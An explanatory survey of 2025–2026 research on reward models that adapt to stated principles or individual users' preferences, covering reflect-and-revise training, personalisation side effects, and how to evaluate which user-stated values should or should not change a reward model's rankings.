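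*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a policy learns when the principles in its reward change from prompt to prompt. Each training prompt came with a random selection from 125 principles, many based on what PRISM participants said they wanted from a language model. The policy wrote a draft, criticised it against the principles and revised it. A generative reward model, which also received the principles, compared the draft with the starting model's answer and the revision with the draft.

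The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 new principles. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which answers followed the principles better. The trained models beat their starting models, which had the same principles in the system prompt, in 83% to 95% of comparisons. They won 67% to 87% of comparisons when the starting model received detailed instructions to criticise and revise its draft. In a smaller check across all the test areas, a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 85% of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in 91%.

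The gains varied more on kinds of principles not used in training. With professional standards for finance, the trained models' win rates against the starting models ranged from 52%, which was indistinguishable from chance, to 82%. With medical standards, they ranged from 63% to 91%. The trained models' final answers were on average about twice as long as those produced with the detailed instructions, but the trained models kept their advantage when the researchers compared only cases where the trained model's answer was shorter.

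Bell and colleagues also trained one of the five starting models with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on feedback from a language model that applies a fixed list of principles. When given new principles in its system prompt, this version lost 77% of comparisons with the model trained on changing principles. The result supports varying the principles during training, but the winning model also had the advantage of revising its drafts.

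An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu first learned the format from examples written largely by GPT-4.1, after which it won 78% of comparisons with the unmodified model. Reinforcement learning with the unmodified model as judge raised this to 89%, and using a stronger judge raised it to 95%. The small unmodified model could therefore judge adherence to principles well enough to improve the trained version, even though it followed them less reliably when writing.

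Bell and colleagues intended the method for rules set by an organisation, such as a school or clinic, and they distinguish this from personalisation. The same training could use values stated by individual users. Whether it would work as well for moral or religious priorities is unknown, because many of the principles concern how an assistant should behave, such as being friendly or making information accessible.

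A reward model can also adapt to a preference shown through examples in its input. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model whose input includes up to 16 earlier choices made by a single standard. More examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) found a limit to this approach in a synthetic test. Models that learned only from which option people chose did well on familiar kinds of preference, but their accuracy fell sharply on a kind absent from training. A reward model given stated values doesn't have to infer them from examples, but it must still work out what they imply for a particular pair of answers.

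### The cost of fitting individual users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fitting reward models to individuals on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, artificial users have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM treats eight existing reward models as users. In TL;DR, five real annotators chose between summaries.

Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method, which trains one model on everyone's choices but learns a numerical representation of each user, was up to 6% more accurate. Personalisation helped more when users disagreed more. It made little difference on TL;DR, where the majority opinion matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and helped most on P-SOUPS, where it matched them only 51% to 59% of the time. In Personal-LLM, the majority agreed with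 one user just 33% of the time, and a separate model captured that user's preferences but the pooled reward model did not.

One of the methods put a user's identification number in front of the prompt. On P-SOUPS, it didn't learn the users' preferences, even with more data. An identification number, unlike a stated value, carries no information about what the user wants, so this result doesn't show that reward models can't use information about a user in the prompt.

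To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately for individual users. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, it became better at predicting their choices, but its scores on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, those scores barely changed.

This harm came from changing the model's weights to fit individuals, so it doesn't show that stating values in the prompt makes a reward model less safe. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences may overwrite abilities not needed to predict those preferences. Training another copy on the same comparisons with pooled labels would show how much of the decline comes from personalisation. When Pitis and colleagues mixed ordinary comparisons with the reversal pairs, accuracy on RewardBench rose by two points, which suggests that a decline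 is avoidable.

### Values that should not change the ranking

A developer may want a reward model to disregard some of what users state. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both distinguish defaults that users can change from limits they cannot. Users can change a default such as tone, for example by asking for harsher criticism than the model would normally give, but they cannot change the model's refusal to help build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Businesses that build products on these models can also narrow what their own users may change.

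These rules for the assistant's behaviour also imply how the reward model used to train it should score replies. If a writer asks for blunt comments on a short story, the reward model should rank the blunt reply higher. If someone asks for jokes that target certain groups, the request should not raise the score of an answer that supplies them. A reward model that ignores stated values but has safe defaults scores the jokes correctly and the comments on the story incorrectly. One that applies every stated value ranks the blunt reply higher, as it should, but also rewards the jokes.

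Averaging the two kinds of case can hide this difference. For example, half of a test's judgements might come from harmless reversal pairs, and the other half from cases where a harmful statement should leave a safe default ranking unchanged.

| Reward model | Harmless values | Harmful values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every statement | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Applies every statement | 100% | 0% | 50% |
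| Applies only harmless values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who used only the average score would choose the reward model that ignores users over the one that always follows them. Separate scores would show what each model gets wrong.

None of the benchmarks in these studies tests a reward model on both kinds of statement. Bell and colleagues came closest, but they tested policies, and they measured how well the models followed new principles separately from how they responded to a list of harmful ones. Learning to follow new principles did not noticeably weaken the models' existing limits. Given the harmful principles, they complied with harmful requests in 0.2% to 0.4% of cases, about as rarely as before training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a system prompt promoting harm led to harmful answers 3.1% of the time before training and 1.9% after.

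The design of *PairPref* (2026) could be adapted to test both. It has 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user makes the same request. In one, an assistant should use a preference it has stored about the user, and in the other it should set that preference aside because it doesn't fit the situation. The main score is the difference in how often the assistant uses the preference in the two situations, so always using it and never using it both score zero. The preferences concern food, films, routines and similar matters. A version for reward models could instead pair a harmless value with a harmful one.

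Someone would still have to decide which values count as harmful, and many cases are less clear than the jokes or the weapon. A person can want power or status without wanting to hurt anyone, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found these among the hardest priorities to steer assistants towards. A reward model that resists all such statements would override some harmless ones. The label should depend on what the user asks for as well as the value. For example, advice on winning a promotion can reasonably reflect a user's ambition, but advice on sabotaging a colleague should not.
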